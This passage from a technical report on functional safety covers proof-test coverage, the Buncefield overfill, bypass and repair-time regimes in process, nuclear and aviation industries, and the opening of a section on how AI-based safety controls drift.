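| 1 year | 90% | 10 years | 0.0133 | No |
| 1 year | 90% | 20 years | 0.0203 | No |
| 8 weeks | 90% | 10 years | 0.0080 | Just |
| 1 year | 90% | 2 years | 0.0077 | Yes |
| 1 year | 99% | 10 years | 0.0076 | Yes |

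Gabriel and his co-authors give 15 to 20 years as a typical interval for overhaul or replacement, so the fourth row is realistic. Testing more often is an expensive remedy. The depot would do better to find out what the test misses and add a step to cover it, such as checking the valve for leaks.

A coverage of 90 per cent can also mean that the test has a nine-in-ten chance of finding each failure, whatever its type. Rausand and Lundteigen mention both readings but do not pursue the difference, which is large. If a careless technician misses one failure in ten at random, the next test will probably find a missed failure, and the shut-off's average PFD is 0.0086. If the procedure never checks for leaks, every test misses a leak and the average is 0.0133. Better training would fix the carelessness, but technicians would still miss leaks until the procedure included a check for them.

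Analysts have little data on coverage. Gabriel and his co-authors found that manufacturers seldom supplied figures, particularly for valves. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, warn that a manufacturer's figure may need checking against the conditions of the actual test. Kriescher's doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves, *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (2025), estimated coverage both by a standard failure analysis and by a model that encodes expert judgement. The two estimates differed by up to 3 per cent for tests that close the valve fully and up to 22 per cent for tests that close it partly. Kriescher suggests that the new method could justify doubling typical test intervals, but leaves further validation to future studies. A plant should want that validation before it tests less often, because whether the tank's shut-off meets its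 target depends on whether coverage is 90 or 99 per cent.

### Partial tests

A depot can test a tank's inlet valve by closing it between deliveries. A refinery may run for years without stopping, and shutting it down and restarting it brings risks. Its technicians can instead do a *partial stroke test*, moving a valve through perhaps 15 per cent of its travel and letting it return. This doesn't interrupt production, and it shows whether the valve is stuck but not whether it would close completely.

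The Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented figures for a valve that technicians can test fully only every four years. Dangerous failures occur at 0.016 a year, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. A partial test every three months can find a jammed valve or a blocked solenoid, the small electrical valve that releases the pressure holding the main valve open. These faults account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year. With the partial tests, the average PFD falls to 0.015. Failures that the partial test cannot find contribute 0.014 of this, so even hourly partial tests could not reduce the average PFD below that level.

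Some companies use the improvement to put off the full test instead. In this example the company could wait almost nine years and keep the original PFD of 0.032, but the result would then depend heavily on the coverage estimate. If the partial test found only half the failures credited to it, the average PFD would be about 0.051. A company that adds partial tests and keeps the four-year full test is safer than before even if it has overestimated the coverage, provided the extra tests do no damage.

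### Late tests

The PFD keeps rising after the due date at the same rate as before. If the tank's yearly test finds every failure, the depot could run the test up to seven weeks late before the average PFD for that interval passed 0.008. With 90 per cent coverage and a ten-year overhaul, there is no margin for delay.

If the depot misses one annual test, the PFD averages 0.014 over the two years but 0.021 in the second year alone. That is three times the first-year average, and at that PFD fatal fires would happen about once in 38,000 years. Averaging the effect of the missed test over the life of the tank hides this increase.

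Companies usually allow a test to be postponed if somebody reviews the delay beforehand. The trade site Inst Tools describes a procedure in which a test becomes overdue at the end of the month it was due, unless the plant has approved a deferral. An overdue test needs a recovery plan. To approve a deferral, staff review the equipment's history, inspect it, recalculate the PFD and obtain management's agreement for a limited period. The inspection may reveal a corroded cable but will not reveal a seized valve, so the new calculation should still count the time from the last full test.

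Software can do much of this work. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Digitalisation Reduce the Burden* (2024) describes systems that list overdue tests and recalculate the average PFD from operating data. A manager could then see that a test is late and how the delay has changed the PFD. The accuracy of the result still depends on the failure rate and coverage that people enter.

### Shared causes in duplicated equipment

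Suppose the depot installs a second, identical shut-off, and either one can stop the flow. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over a test interval, or 0.000065 with yearly tests. Multiplying the two shut-offs' separate averages would give 0.000049. Brissaud and Oliveira warn against multiplying averages like this. The calculation ignores the fact that shut-offs tested on the same day are also least reliable on the same day.

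The error from assuming independence is much larger. Engineers commonly use the *beta factor*, β, the share of a device's failures that come from a cause affecting all the duplicates. The average PFD for the pair is then approximately:

((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

If β is 10 per cent, the result is 0.00075, more than eleven times the figure for independent failures. Shared causes account for 93 per cent of it. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly find that, with the same β, shared causes make up about 87 per cent of the PFD for three sensors of which two must work.

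The second shut-off is still worth having, because it reduces the PFD to about a ninth of its value with one shut-off. A third identical one would add little. The depot would gain more from using a different type of sensor or a separate maintenance team, either of which would reduce β. It could also test the two shut-offs six months apart. A shared fault would then be found at whichever test came first, and the PFD would fall by about half, provided that a technician who finds one shut-off broken always checks the other.

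### Revising the failure rate from test records

A design calculation usually takes its failure rate from equipment on other sites. Test records can correct that rate. The simplest estimate divides the number of failures by the total hours in service. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures in ten years, which gives 0.21 failures per million hours. Green and Bell recommend this division only when there are more than ten failures, and a statistical method when there are fewer.

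Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, give an example with 35 valves that release gas pressure in an emergency. The designers assumed 2.9 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Technicians found one failure in three years, which suggests a rate of 1.1, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.056 to 5.2. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore combine the records with the design figure. With their default uncertainty, the formula is:

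updated rate = (1 + failures found) ÷ (1/λ + hours in service)

The design rate, λ, carries the same weight as one failure observed in 1/λ hours. For the 35 valves, the updated rate is 1.6 failures per million hours.

For the tank's single shut-off, ten yearly tests without a failure would lower the estimated failure rate from 1.6 to 1.4 per million hours, and the average PFD from 0.0070 to 0.0061. If one of the ten tests had found a failure, the estimated rate would rise to 2.8 and the average PFD to 0.012, well above the target. One failure should therefore prompt a review of the test interval, even after technicians have repaired the fault.

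Hauge and Lundteigen allow a plant to consider doubling the test interval only if the observed rate is less than half the design rate and the whole 90 per cent confidence interval is below the design rate. They require the plant to halve the test interval if the observed rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval is above the design rate. The 35 valves meet neither set of conditions.

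Such caution is right for a decision to test less often, but it also means that a decision to test more often requires strong evidence. At the design failure rate, the 35 valves should produce between two and three failures in three years, but the rule would not require more frequent tests until technicians had found seven. If the valves failed twice as often as the designers assumed, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of finding fewer than seven, and the plant would keep its existing test interval. For a control that protects lives, it would be better to require weaker evidence to shorten the interval than to lengthen it.

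Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, comes closer to this. He sets the test interval using a failure rate that the true rate has about a 70 per cent chance of being below. For the tank's shut-off, with the same uncertainty as before, his formula raises the assumed rate from 1.6 to 2.1 per million hours and the average PFD to 0.0091, so yearly tests would not be enough even before anything had failed. Vatn also reduces the weight of old data by a tenth at each update, perhaps every three years, because a valve's early record is a poorer guide to its condition once the valve has begun to wear.

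These calculations depend on what technicians write down. Green and Bell want technicians to record the equipment's condition as they found it and as they left it, and whether it would have worked in a real emergency. If somebody frees a sticking valve, tests it and records a pass, the failure never enters the count. They also ask reviewers to look for slower responses and shifting readings from one test to the next, which can reveal a decline before anything fails.

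### When the model is reasonable

The choice of mathematical technique matters little. Brissaud and Oliveira applied four techniques, from simplified equations to computer simulation, to the same set of cases and got very similar results. All four used the same assumptions, so an engineer cannot use their agreement to judge whether those assumptions hold on a particular site.

A constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption for electronics in mid-life and for mechanical parts replaced before they wear out, but it is doubtful for an old valve exposed to corrosion. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* notes that engineers use the Weibull distribution instead for mechanical equipment whose failure rate rises with age. If the shut-off's failure rate had doubled by its tenth year, the average PFD in that year would be about 0.014, even with perfect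 yearly tests.

The model also assumes that the shut-off is as good as new after every test. This is reasonable if technicians fit a new unit and check it, but less so if they work a stuck valve back and forth until it moves, because whatever made it stick may still be there. Passing a test does not restore ageing equipment to its original condition either. A valve that passes is still a year older than at its last test and more likely to fail in the coming year.

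Finally, the formulas leave out any harm done by testing. This is a fair approximation for an electronic check that leaves the equipment in place, but it becomes doubtful when tests are frequent or technicians have to disconnect equipment. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, calculate that a pressure-relief function called on twenty times a year might need a test every ten days to meet its target PFD. They consider this unrealistic and expect the wear from such frequent testing to make the equipment less reliable. They recommend giving credit for successful responses to real demands, which also exercise the equipment.

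A technician can also leave a control disabled after testing it, as happened to the high-level switch at Buncefield. If this happens after one test in a thousand and nobody notices until the next test, it adds 0.001 to the average PFD. That would raise the PFD of the tank's shut-off from 0.0070 to 0.0080 and use up its entire margin, even though the regulator's specialists regard that error rate as very low for people. More frequent tests would not reduce this part of the PFD, because each one carries the same chance of error. Having a second person check that the shut-off is back in service would reduce it.

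## What happens when a control is impaired

A calculated PFD helps only if somebody acts when a control gets worse. At Buncefield in 2005, supervisors knew that a petrol tank's gauge kept sticking, but the depot went on filling the tank. Nobody on the site knew that the tank's shut-off switch could not work.

### The fire at Buncefield

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency jointly investigated the accident at the Buncefield depot as the Competent Authority, the regulator for major-hazard sites. They could not publish the underlying causes until the criminal trials had ended. *Buncefield* (Competent Authority, 2011) deals mainly with the part of the depot owned by Hertfordshire Oil Storage, a joint venture of Total and Chevron that Total's staff ran from day to day.

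Tank 912 held six million litres. A gauge showed the level on a control-room screen and triggered three alarms as the petrol rose. An independent high-level switch above them should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm.

The tank returned to service on 31 August 2005 after maintenance. Over the next 102 days the gauge stuck 14 times, a rate of about fifty a year. Chambers used one gauge failure in ten years as the figure typical of overfill studies. Supervisors sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff never properly identified the cause.

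The switch dated from July 2004 and had a lever for testing. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, as the tank's floating lid would. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal but could not trip when it was any lower. Tank 912 did not need the low position, which the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had included so that the same model could also detect low levels. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but TAV did not make the padlock's purpose clear. Motherwell's staff thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever either stayed down after a test or was free to fall.

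Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because the technician began by raising the lever, which sounded the alarm wherever the lever had been resting. The switch could therefore pass every test even if it was useless between tests.

Meanwhile the depot's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because it took over the business of a Shell terminal next door that closed in 2002. Tank space was short, and supervisors diverted batches from one tank to another to avoid overfilling. They controlled only one of the three pipelines that fed the site and could not see the flow rate in the other two. They worked 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes 84 hours in seven days. They had also come to rely routinely on the alarms when filling tanks, though the alarms were meant to catch mistakes, and when space was tight they occasionally let the level rise past the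 highest of the three alarms.

The depot had an electronic defect log, but nobody entered the 14 gauge failures in it, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Supervisors tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for shift handover. The handover form covered only the pipeline they controlled. One supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

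A delivery into Tank 912 began at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck again. The alarms took their reading from the gauge, so they stayed silent while the tank filled. The gauging system's only screen could fully show just one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Later in the night the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, but the supervisors did not know. The switch did not operate, and petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37.

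The vapour spread to about 360 metres across. It ignited just after 06:01, probably from a spark when a fire pump started. By then more than 250,000 litres (at least 185 tonnes) had escaped, though the commonly quoted figure is 300 tonnes. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The toll might have been worse on a working day, when the neighbouring industrial estate would have been busy. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

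Permission to fill the tank never depended on whether its gauge or switch was working. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, and they kept using the tank until the new one arrived three months later. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, ran for at least nine months without a working switch. The site's safety report required a formal review when anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch. Auditors checked that the site had procedures but not whether people followed them. Managers never considered the gauge and switch faults together, although the Competent Authority observes that each fault made the depot depend more on the other device.

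### Causes of degradation

Conventional controls lose effectiveness for several reasons, and a scheduled test is good at finding only one of them.

| Cause | Example at a fuel tank | Would a scheduled test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure | The shut-off valve seizes | Usually, if the test covers that fault |
| Harm from testing or maintenance | A technician leaves the test lever down | Only if somebody checks the control as found, before touching it |
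| Deliberate bypass | An engineer overrides the sensor for a repair and forgets to restore it | Only if the test runs through the overridden part |
| Changed demand | The depot takes more deliveries or pumps faster | No |
| Organisational neglect | Nobody follows up repeated faults | No, and the tests themselves may lapse |

Even a good test can miss a hidden failure that comes and goes. A gauge that sticks once a week will probably pass on the day of the test, and only a count of its faults over time will show how bad the problem is.

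Maintenance does harm often enough that HSE, in its *Discipline guidance* for assessing safety reports, asks sites for examples of how they limit it as a cause of major accidents. A check by a second person helps only if that person knows the correct state. At Buncefield, a second technician would probably also have thought that the padlock did not matter.

Engineers bypass a safety function to test it, to replace a faulty part or to get through a start-up, when pressures and levels are outside their normal range. A bypass is deliberate, so someone knows about it, and the usual danger is that this information gets lost. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for offshore inspectors, lists overrides of safety systems among the things that each shift must hand over to the next. For start-ups, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls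 Bypass* recommends a timer that fully restores the protection after a set period, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

More frequent deliveries can also increase demand on the shut-off, even if pumping is no faster. Suppose deliveries to the tank in the earlier calculations increase fourfold and staff open the wrong valve four times as often, once every two years. The shut-off now needs a PFD of 0.002 instead of 0.008. If its PFD is still 0.0070, fatal fires happen about once every 29,000 years, nearly three and a half times the tolerable frequency, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

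Neglect makes all the other causes worse. It has no failure rate that an analyst could put in a formula, but it leaves signs such as overdue tests, repeated call-outs for the same device and defects that stay open for months. The Competent Authority believes that a few simple indicators would have alerted the managers at Buncefield. Maintenance errors, rising demand and neglect were all present there, and the scheduled test of the switch revealed none of them.

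### Bypass and repair in process plants

Once a site knows that a control is impaired, it has to decide whether to keep running. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) set different rules for this decision depending on the design.

If the faulty part has a working duplicate, the plant may keep running during the repair. The repair must be finished within the time the designers assumed when they calculated the PFD. If it takes longer, the plant must go to a safe state, which may mean shutting down only the section that depends on the faulty part.

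If the part has no duplicate and the function acts only on demand, like the tank's shut-off, other measures must reduce risk by at least as much as the healthy function did until the repair is finished. The same time limit applies. If the function works continuously, as a burner control might, the plant must go to a safe state at once, before the fault can cause an accident.

The requirement for equal risk reduction is hard to meet. The tank's shut-off has a PFD of 0.0070, so it reduces risk by a factor of about 143. A person posted at the valve is usually credited with a factor of ten at most, so the depot would have to stop filling the tank.

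The second edition, from 2016, is more flexible. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, quotes its main clauses on bypass. A plant may run with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that "compensating measures are in place and that they provide adequate risk reduction". Operators must know the maximum time allowed and what to do before, during and after the bypass. A note suggests limiting the number of bypasses active at once. According to the trade site Instrumentation Tools, the edition also requires sites to authorise and log every bypass, and to keep alarms and manual shutdown working in the meantime. Elliott's employer sells software for managing bypasses, but these requirements are sensible whether or not a site uses such software.

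"Adequate" leaves the site more room for judgement than "at least equal". This is useful when a short repair carries little risk and a shutdown carries a lot. But the site may again give its temporary measures too much credit, because it assesses them itself while it is losing money or about to lose money.

The time limit also has a weaker basis than it appears to have. Ed Marszal, who presents the Kenexis podcast and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, says that designers usually enter 72 hours as the repair time. He traces this to a device that fails at half past five on a Friday and waits for the day shift on Monday. The figure comes from working hours, not from the risk of running without the device for a weekend.

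Total's refinery at Port Arthur in Texas shows how such rules work in practice. Deshpande, in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, describes its procedure using a petrol tank much like the one in our example, with an alarm and a SIL 2 shut-off. If the shut-off appears to be faulty, the operator must first confirm that the instrument is wrong and the tank is not really overfull. The operator may then bypass the shut-off and take extra precautions:

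- check that the delivery is going to the right tank and that the tank has room for it
- compare the rise in level with the flow rate
- watch the level throughout the filling
- stop filling if a level transmitter reports a fault

The refinery never allows a bypass during an upset of unknown cause. Other bypasses are limited to 60 hours, or five shifts. After that, a shift supervisor or superintendent can authorise "extended use" for a stated number of hours. When those run out, the refinery must put in place a long-term plan that gives protection equivalent to the bypassed function.

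This bypass procedure is far better than what happened at Buncefield, because somebody has to notice the fault, record it and sign for it. But most of the precautions rely on an operator, probably the same one who answers the alarm, so if that operator is distracted, they could all fail at once. When the 60 hours end, someone can also sign an extension before a stop is required, and that person may be the shift supervisor who approved the bypass.

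### Completion times in nuclear plants

US federal regulations require each reactor's licence to include technical specifications. These contain *limiting conditions for operation*, which set out the minimum equipment that must be working. If a reactor falls short, its operators must follow a listed action within a *completion time* or shut the reactor down. The completion time starts when the operators discover the shortfall, which may be long after the equipment failed.

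The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors require two independent trains of emergency core cooling. With one train out of service, the reactor may stay at power for 72 hours. If the train is still out after that, the operators have six more hours to shut down the reactor. If a failure is so serious that no listed action covers it, they must start preparing to shut down within one hour and have the reactor shut down within seven hours.

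Engineers originally set many of these completion times by judgement. The Commission now also accepts calculations, and its Regulatory Guide 1.177, revised in 2021, gives limits for a plant that wants to lengthen a completion time permanently. One outage of the new length should add less than one in a million to the chance of core damage and less than one in ten million to the chance of a large early release of radioactivity.

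Many plants can go further and calculate a completion time for the equipment that is actually out of service on the day. They follow a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, known as NEI 06-09. The basic formula is:

completion time in years = 0.00001 ÷ (core damage frequency now − normal core damage frequency)

If an outage raises the frequency of core damage by 0.0005 a year, the reactor may run for about seven days (0.02 years), at which point the added probability of core damage reaches the limit of one in 100,000. The limit for large early releases is one in a million, and the shorter of the two times applies. If a second piece of equipment fails, the operators have to recalculate the time. Once the added risk reaches a tenth of either limit, they must take further precautions, such as postponing other maintenance.

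Two other limits prevent extreme results. No calculated time may exceed 30 days, however small the added risk. A plant also may not deliberately enter a state in which the expected frequency of core damage is above once in a thousand years, even for a few minutes. These limits matter because the calculation depends on the plant's risk model, and if the model omits a shared cause of failure, the calculated time will be too long.

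### Minimum equipment lists in aviation

An airliner has thousands of parts, and a few may be broken at any time. For each aircraft type, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a master list of items that may be out of order at takeoff without making the flight unsafe. Each airline then writes its own *minimum equipment list*, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must be working.

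The list puts each item in one of four repair categories. Category B allows three days for repair, category C ten and category D 120. Each category A item has its own limit, which may be set in flights rather than days. The count starts at midnight after the crew or a mechanic records the fault. An auxiliary power unit, the small engine that supplies electricity on the ground, typically gets ten days.

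The aircraft may fly until the repair deadline if the airline follows the conditions for that item. Mechanics may have to lock a valve shut, and pilots may have to avoid icing or fly lower. After the deadline, the aircraft cannot leave until somebody has repaired the item. American airlines can get permission to extend the limits for categories B and C, but they must tell the regulator when they use it.

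The people who write the master list also have to consider what would happen if another important item failed during the flight, so an aircraft can lose a listed item and still have some protection against a further failure. Pilots with several broken items must consider how the faults interact, which nobody did for the gauge and the switch at Buncefield.

| Regime | What starts the clock | What is allowed meanwhile | When time runs out |
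|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Detection of the fault, or the start of a bypass | Operation with compensating measures | Safe state under the 2003 rules; some sites allow extensions |
| Nuclear, fixed times | Discovery that required equipment is not working | Operation at power while operators follow the listed action | Shutdown within a set number of hours |
| Nuclear, calculated times | The same | Operation until the added risk reaches a limit, for 30 days at most | Shutdown |
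| Minimum equipment list | A record of the fault | Flights under the conditions for that item | The aircraft stays on the ground |

The most important difference is who sets the limit on operating with an impaired control, and when. Nuclear and aviation regulators approve the limit before a fault occurs, so a supervisor with a delivery waiting cannot make an exception. Process plants mostly set their own limits, which is also best done before a fault occurs.

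All three regimes depend on somebody finding and recording the fault. None of their repair time limits would have started to run for the new switch at Buncefield, because everybody thought it worked. Each time a supervisor freed the gauge, the fault was apparently over and the count would have stopped, so the gauge could have stuck 14 times without reaching a three-day limit. A rule on repair time therefore also needs a rule on repeated faults, for example that a second failure from an unknown cause counts as continuous until somebody finds the cause.

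### A time limit for the tank

The nuclear formula also works for a petrol tank. With the alarm working and the shut-off tested yearly, fatal fires happen 0.00000875 times a year. The responsible body tolerates up to 0.00001 a year, so outages at the depot can add at most 0.00000125 in a year.

If the alarm fails, the frequency of fatal fires rises tenfold to 0.0000875 a year, an increase of 0.00007875. The permitted outage is then:

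0.00000125 ÷ 0.00007875 = 0.0159 years, or about six days

The same calculation for other outages gives very different limits.

| What is out of service | Fatal fires per year during the outage | Permitted outage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.0000875 | 5.8 days |
| Shut-off, with a watcher who fails one time in ten | 0.000125 | 3.9 days |
| Shut-off, with no substitute | 0.00125 | 9 hours |
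| Alarm and shut-off | 0.0125 | 53 minutes |

A single outage that reaches its limit uses up the whole year's allowance. A depot that loses its alarm for four days in March and another four in October has exceeded that allowance.

Seventy-two hours without the shut-off or any substitute would add a little over 0.00001 to the chance of a fatal fire, which is more than the depot should accept in a full year. The usual wait until Monday is therefore far too long. With a watcher at the valve, 72 hours is within the allowance, as long as the watcher does not also answer the alarm.

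The 72-hour repair has little effect in a design calculation because it is averaged over decades. If diagnostics find a fault in the shut-off once in 71 years, the repair adds only about 0.0001 to the average PFD. This average is suitable for choosing equipment but not for deciding whether to accept a delivery during the repair, because the rare fault has already happened.

The six-day limit for the alarm also depends on when the alarm fails, because the shut-off becomes less reliable between its yearly tests. If the alarm fails straight after a test of the shut-off, the depot could run without it for about 46 days. If it fails shortly before the next test, the limit is about three days. Testing the shut-off as soon as the alarm fails would take perhaps an hour and could let the depot run without the alarm for several more weeks.

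The depot can also reduce the demand. If it halves its deliveries to the tank during the outage, and wrong-valve errors also fall by half, the six-day limit rises to about 13 days. If it stops filling the tank, overfilling is no longer possible and that time need not count toward the limit.

The limit of about six days is sensitive to the shut-off's probability of failure on demand (PFD). The margin of 0.00000125 comes from the gap between the estimated PFD of 0.0070 and the target of 0.008. If the true PFD is 0.008, about 14 per cent higher than estimated, there is no margin and the permitted outage is zero. Failure rates are rarely known that precisely, so "about six days" is better read as "days rather than weeks". The depot could obtain a firmer limit by installing a better shut-off, which would leave more margin for faults elsewhere.

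An average over the year also allows very high risk for very short periods. According to the table, the depot could fill the tank for 53 minutes with neither control working, at 1,250 times the tolerable frequency. Roche and Summers, in *The SIS Just Broke! What Now?*, warn that knowingly running with a faulty safety system can push the peak risk above a company's limits. At the other extreme, a rule that the risk must never exceed the tolerable frequency would stop filling the moment the alarm failed. The nuclear approach, which combines a time allowance with a ceiling on risk, is better than either. If the depot set the ceiling at ten times the tolerable frequency, it could run for a few days without the alarm but could not fill the tank without the shut-off, even with somebody watching.

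### When nobody knows whether the control works

These limits apply to a control known to be broken. More often, nobody knows whether the control works, because a test is overdue or it has not been checked since a technician worked on it. The site could assume that it works, assume that it has failed, or give it partial credit.

Nuclear operators presume that equipment works if the only problem is a missed test. The standard specifications let them run a test up to a quarter of its normal interval late. If they discover they have missed it altogether, they have 24 hours or one more full interval to do it, whichever is longer, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. A delay of more than 24 hours requires a risk evaluation. The argument for this is that most tests find nothing wrong, so stopping the tank's deliveries whenever a test was a day late would nearly always be a waste.

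However, a test that usually passes is a reason for confidence only while someone keeps doing it. A switch left untested for ten years would also have been expected to pass each year, so expecting a pass is no substitute for testing.

Partial credit takes account of this, because the shut-off's calculated PFD keeps rising and reaches about 0.028 if its yearly test is a year late. This works well for ordinary wear, for which the depot has a failure rate. It works badly when the doubt concerns a mistake, such as a lever in the wrong position. The depot then has to estimate the probability *q* that the control is disabled, and if *p* is its PFD when healthy:

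PFD with doubt = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

For the shut-off, *p* is 0.0070, and a *q* of only one in a thousand raises the PFD to the target of 0.008. If the depot thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that somebody left the shut-off disabled, the PFD is 0.017 and the function drops to SIL 1. At one in ten, the PFD is 0.106, and the shut-off is no more reliable than the alarm. Doubt about whether the alarm is disabled matters less, because the analysis already assumes that the alarm fails one time in ten. A one in ten chance that it is disabled raises its PFD only from 0.1 to 0.19.

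A small chance that a control is disabled matters most when the control is otherwise highly reliable. A depot that relies on a SIL 2 shut-off cannot ignore even a small chance that someone left it disabled. The depot has no good data for estimating that chance, so it is usually quicker to check the shut-off.

Presuming that a doubtful control has failed is safer as long as stopping is safe. Stopping a delivery to a fuel tank is normally safe, since the delivery can wait or go elsewhere. Shutting down and restarting a refinery adds risk. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, so if the doubtful control is part of the cooling system, the operators may be safer staying at power while they check it. Suppose stopping and restarting a plant carried a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident, and running without a control carried the same extra risk as running the tank without its shut-off.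 Shutting down would then be safer only if the repair took longer than three days.

The safe state also has to be available. At Buncefield, the screen showed a red emergency stop button that should have closed the tank valves. According to the Competent Authority, nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Apart from the high-level switches, the only ways to stop two of the three pipelines in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

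False alarms can also stop deliveries unnecessarily. Suppose an automatic monitor checks the shut-off every month and wrongly reports a fault once in a hundred checks, while the shut-off develops a hidden fault in about one month in 850. Even if the monitor catches every real fault, roughly nine in ten of its reports will be false. If each report halts deliveries for a day, the staff will soon look for a way to override the monitor. The depot would do better to run a manual test promptly after each report and stop filling only until the result is in.

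The strongest argument against presuming that a control works is that the presumption discourages testing. If a failed test stops deliveries and a missed test has no consequence, a manager under pressure does best by not testing. Sites that test diligently will have the most stoppages and will look worse than sites where nobody checks. An overdue test should therefore restrict a site's operations at least as much as a failed one.

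Penalizing failure too heavily would also backfire, because it would tempt technicians to fix faults quietly before a test. A fixed repair period with compensating measures gives people less reason to hide faults, because a site can report one without having to shut down immediately. Aviation's lists do this well, although the repair period starts when the fault is recorded, so a crew far from its home base still has a reason to delay writing it down.

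The right presumption therefore depends on why the site is in doubt. If a control has a good record and its test is merely late, partial credit is reasonable, up to a ceiling fixed in advance. If there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as a repeated fault, an undocumented repair or a new device that nobody has tested in its working position, the site should treat the control as failed until a test shows otherwise. The gauge on Tank 912 met this condition by its second unexplained failure, which was more than enough reason to start a time limit, and the switch met it on the day it was installed. Testing the switch with its lever in the normal position would have meant lifting the weight under the switch, as the floating lid would. If the alarm had then stayed silent, the site would have known that the lever was too low.

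## Why controls around AI systems drift differently

The proof-test calculations describe equipment that wears out, but a trained AI model has no parts that wear. Its answers get worse because something around the model changed or because someone replaced it, and a test designed for a valve may not detect either change.

The depot could use AI around its petrol tank in several ways, and the safety control would drift differently in each. It could point a camera at the roof vents and have an image-recognition model close the inlet valve when petrol spills out. That model can drift in almost every way that matters. It could instead let an AI planner choose the tank for each delivery, and rely on the ordinary shut-off at 19.92 metres if the planner chooses a full one. The shut-off hardly drifts. Or an engineer could use a language model to help write the program for the shut-off's logic unit.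 No AI would then be running when petrol flows, and the program would stay the same until somebody rewrote it.

### Where the AI sits

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish these three arrangements in a technical report from January 2024, TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers a grading by how close the AI comes to the safety function, which looks like this for the tank:

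| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions inside the safety system | The camera model closes the valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | A model checks whether the valve is closing more slowly than it used to |
| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the safety system | A language model helps write the logic unit's program |
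| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planner changes how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because the two are separated | A model forecasts petrol sales on another computer |

A second scale runs from Class I to Class III. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology also needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For Class III, TR 5469 identifies no methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can span several classes. For example, the code libraries under a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. The depot could therefore use the camera model to close the valve only if it could make a case for Class II. At every level except D, the model must also finish learning before it enters service.

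TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are now writing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to follow it. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, gives 26 February 2025 as the start of the project. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, AI and functional safety specialists are drafting the series in a joint working group. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the entry for Part 3, shows that comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The October 2026 paper *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* still describes the specification as a committee draft under development, so a company designing an AI safety function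 today has no finished international specification to meet.

That paper also explains why level D is attractive. A company can rely on existing risk reduction measures and may even let the model keep learning in service. But a change in how people use the model can invalidate a level D rating, even if the software stays the same. If the depot's operators start using the sales forecast to judge how much room a tank will have, the forecast affects how often the shut-off has to act, so it belongs in level C.

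### What changes after approval

*Data drift* is a change in a model's inputs from those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. Worn equipment can have the same effect, as when a loose mounting makes a camera shake. So can a repair, if the replacement sensor has a slightly different voltage offset. The depot's camera model might be trained on images from a dry summer and then have to work in fog.

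In *concept drift*, the inputs may look the same while the right answer changes. TR 5469 describes a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close a worker may safely stand to a machine. If somebody speeds the machine up, a distance that used to be safe no longer is. Concept drift can affect conventional controls too, as it did the tank's shut-off when the depot doubled its pumping rate.

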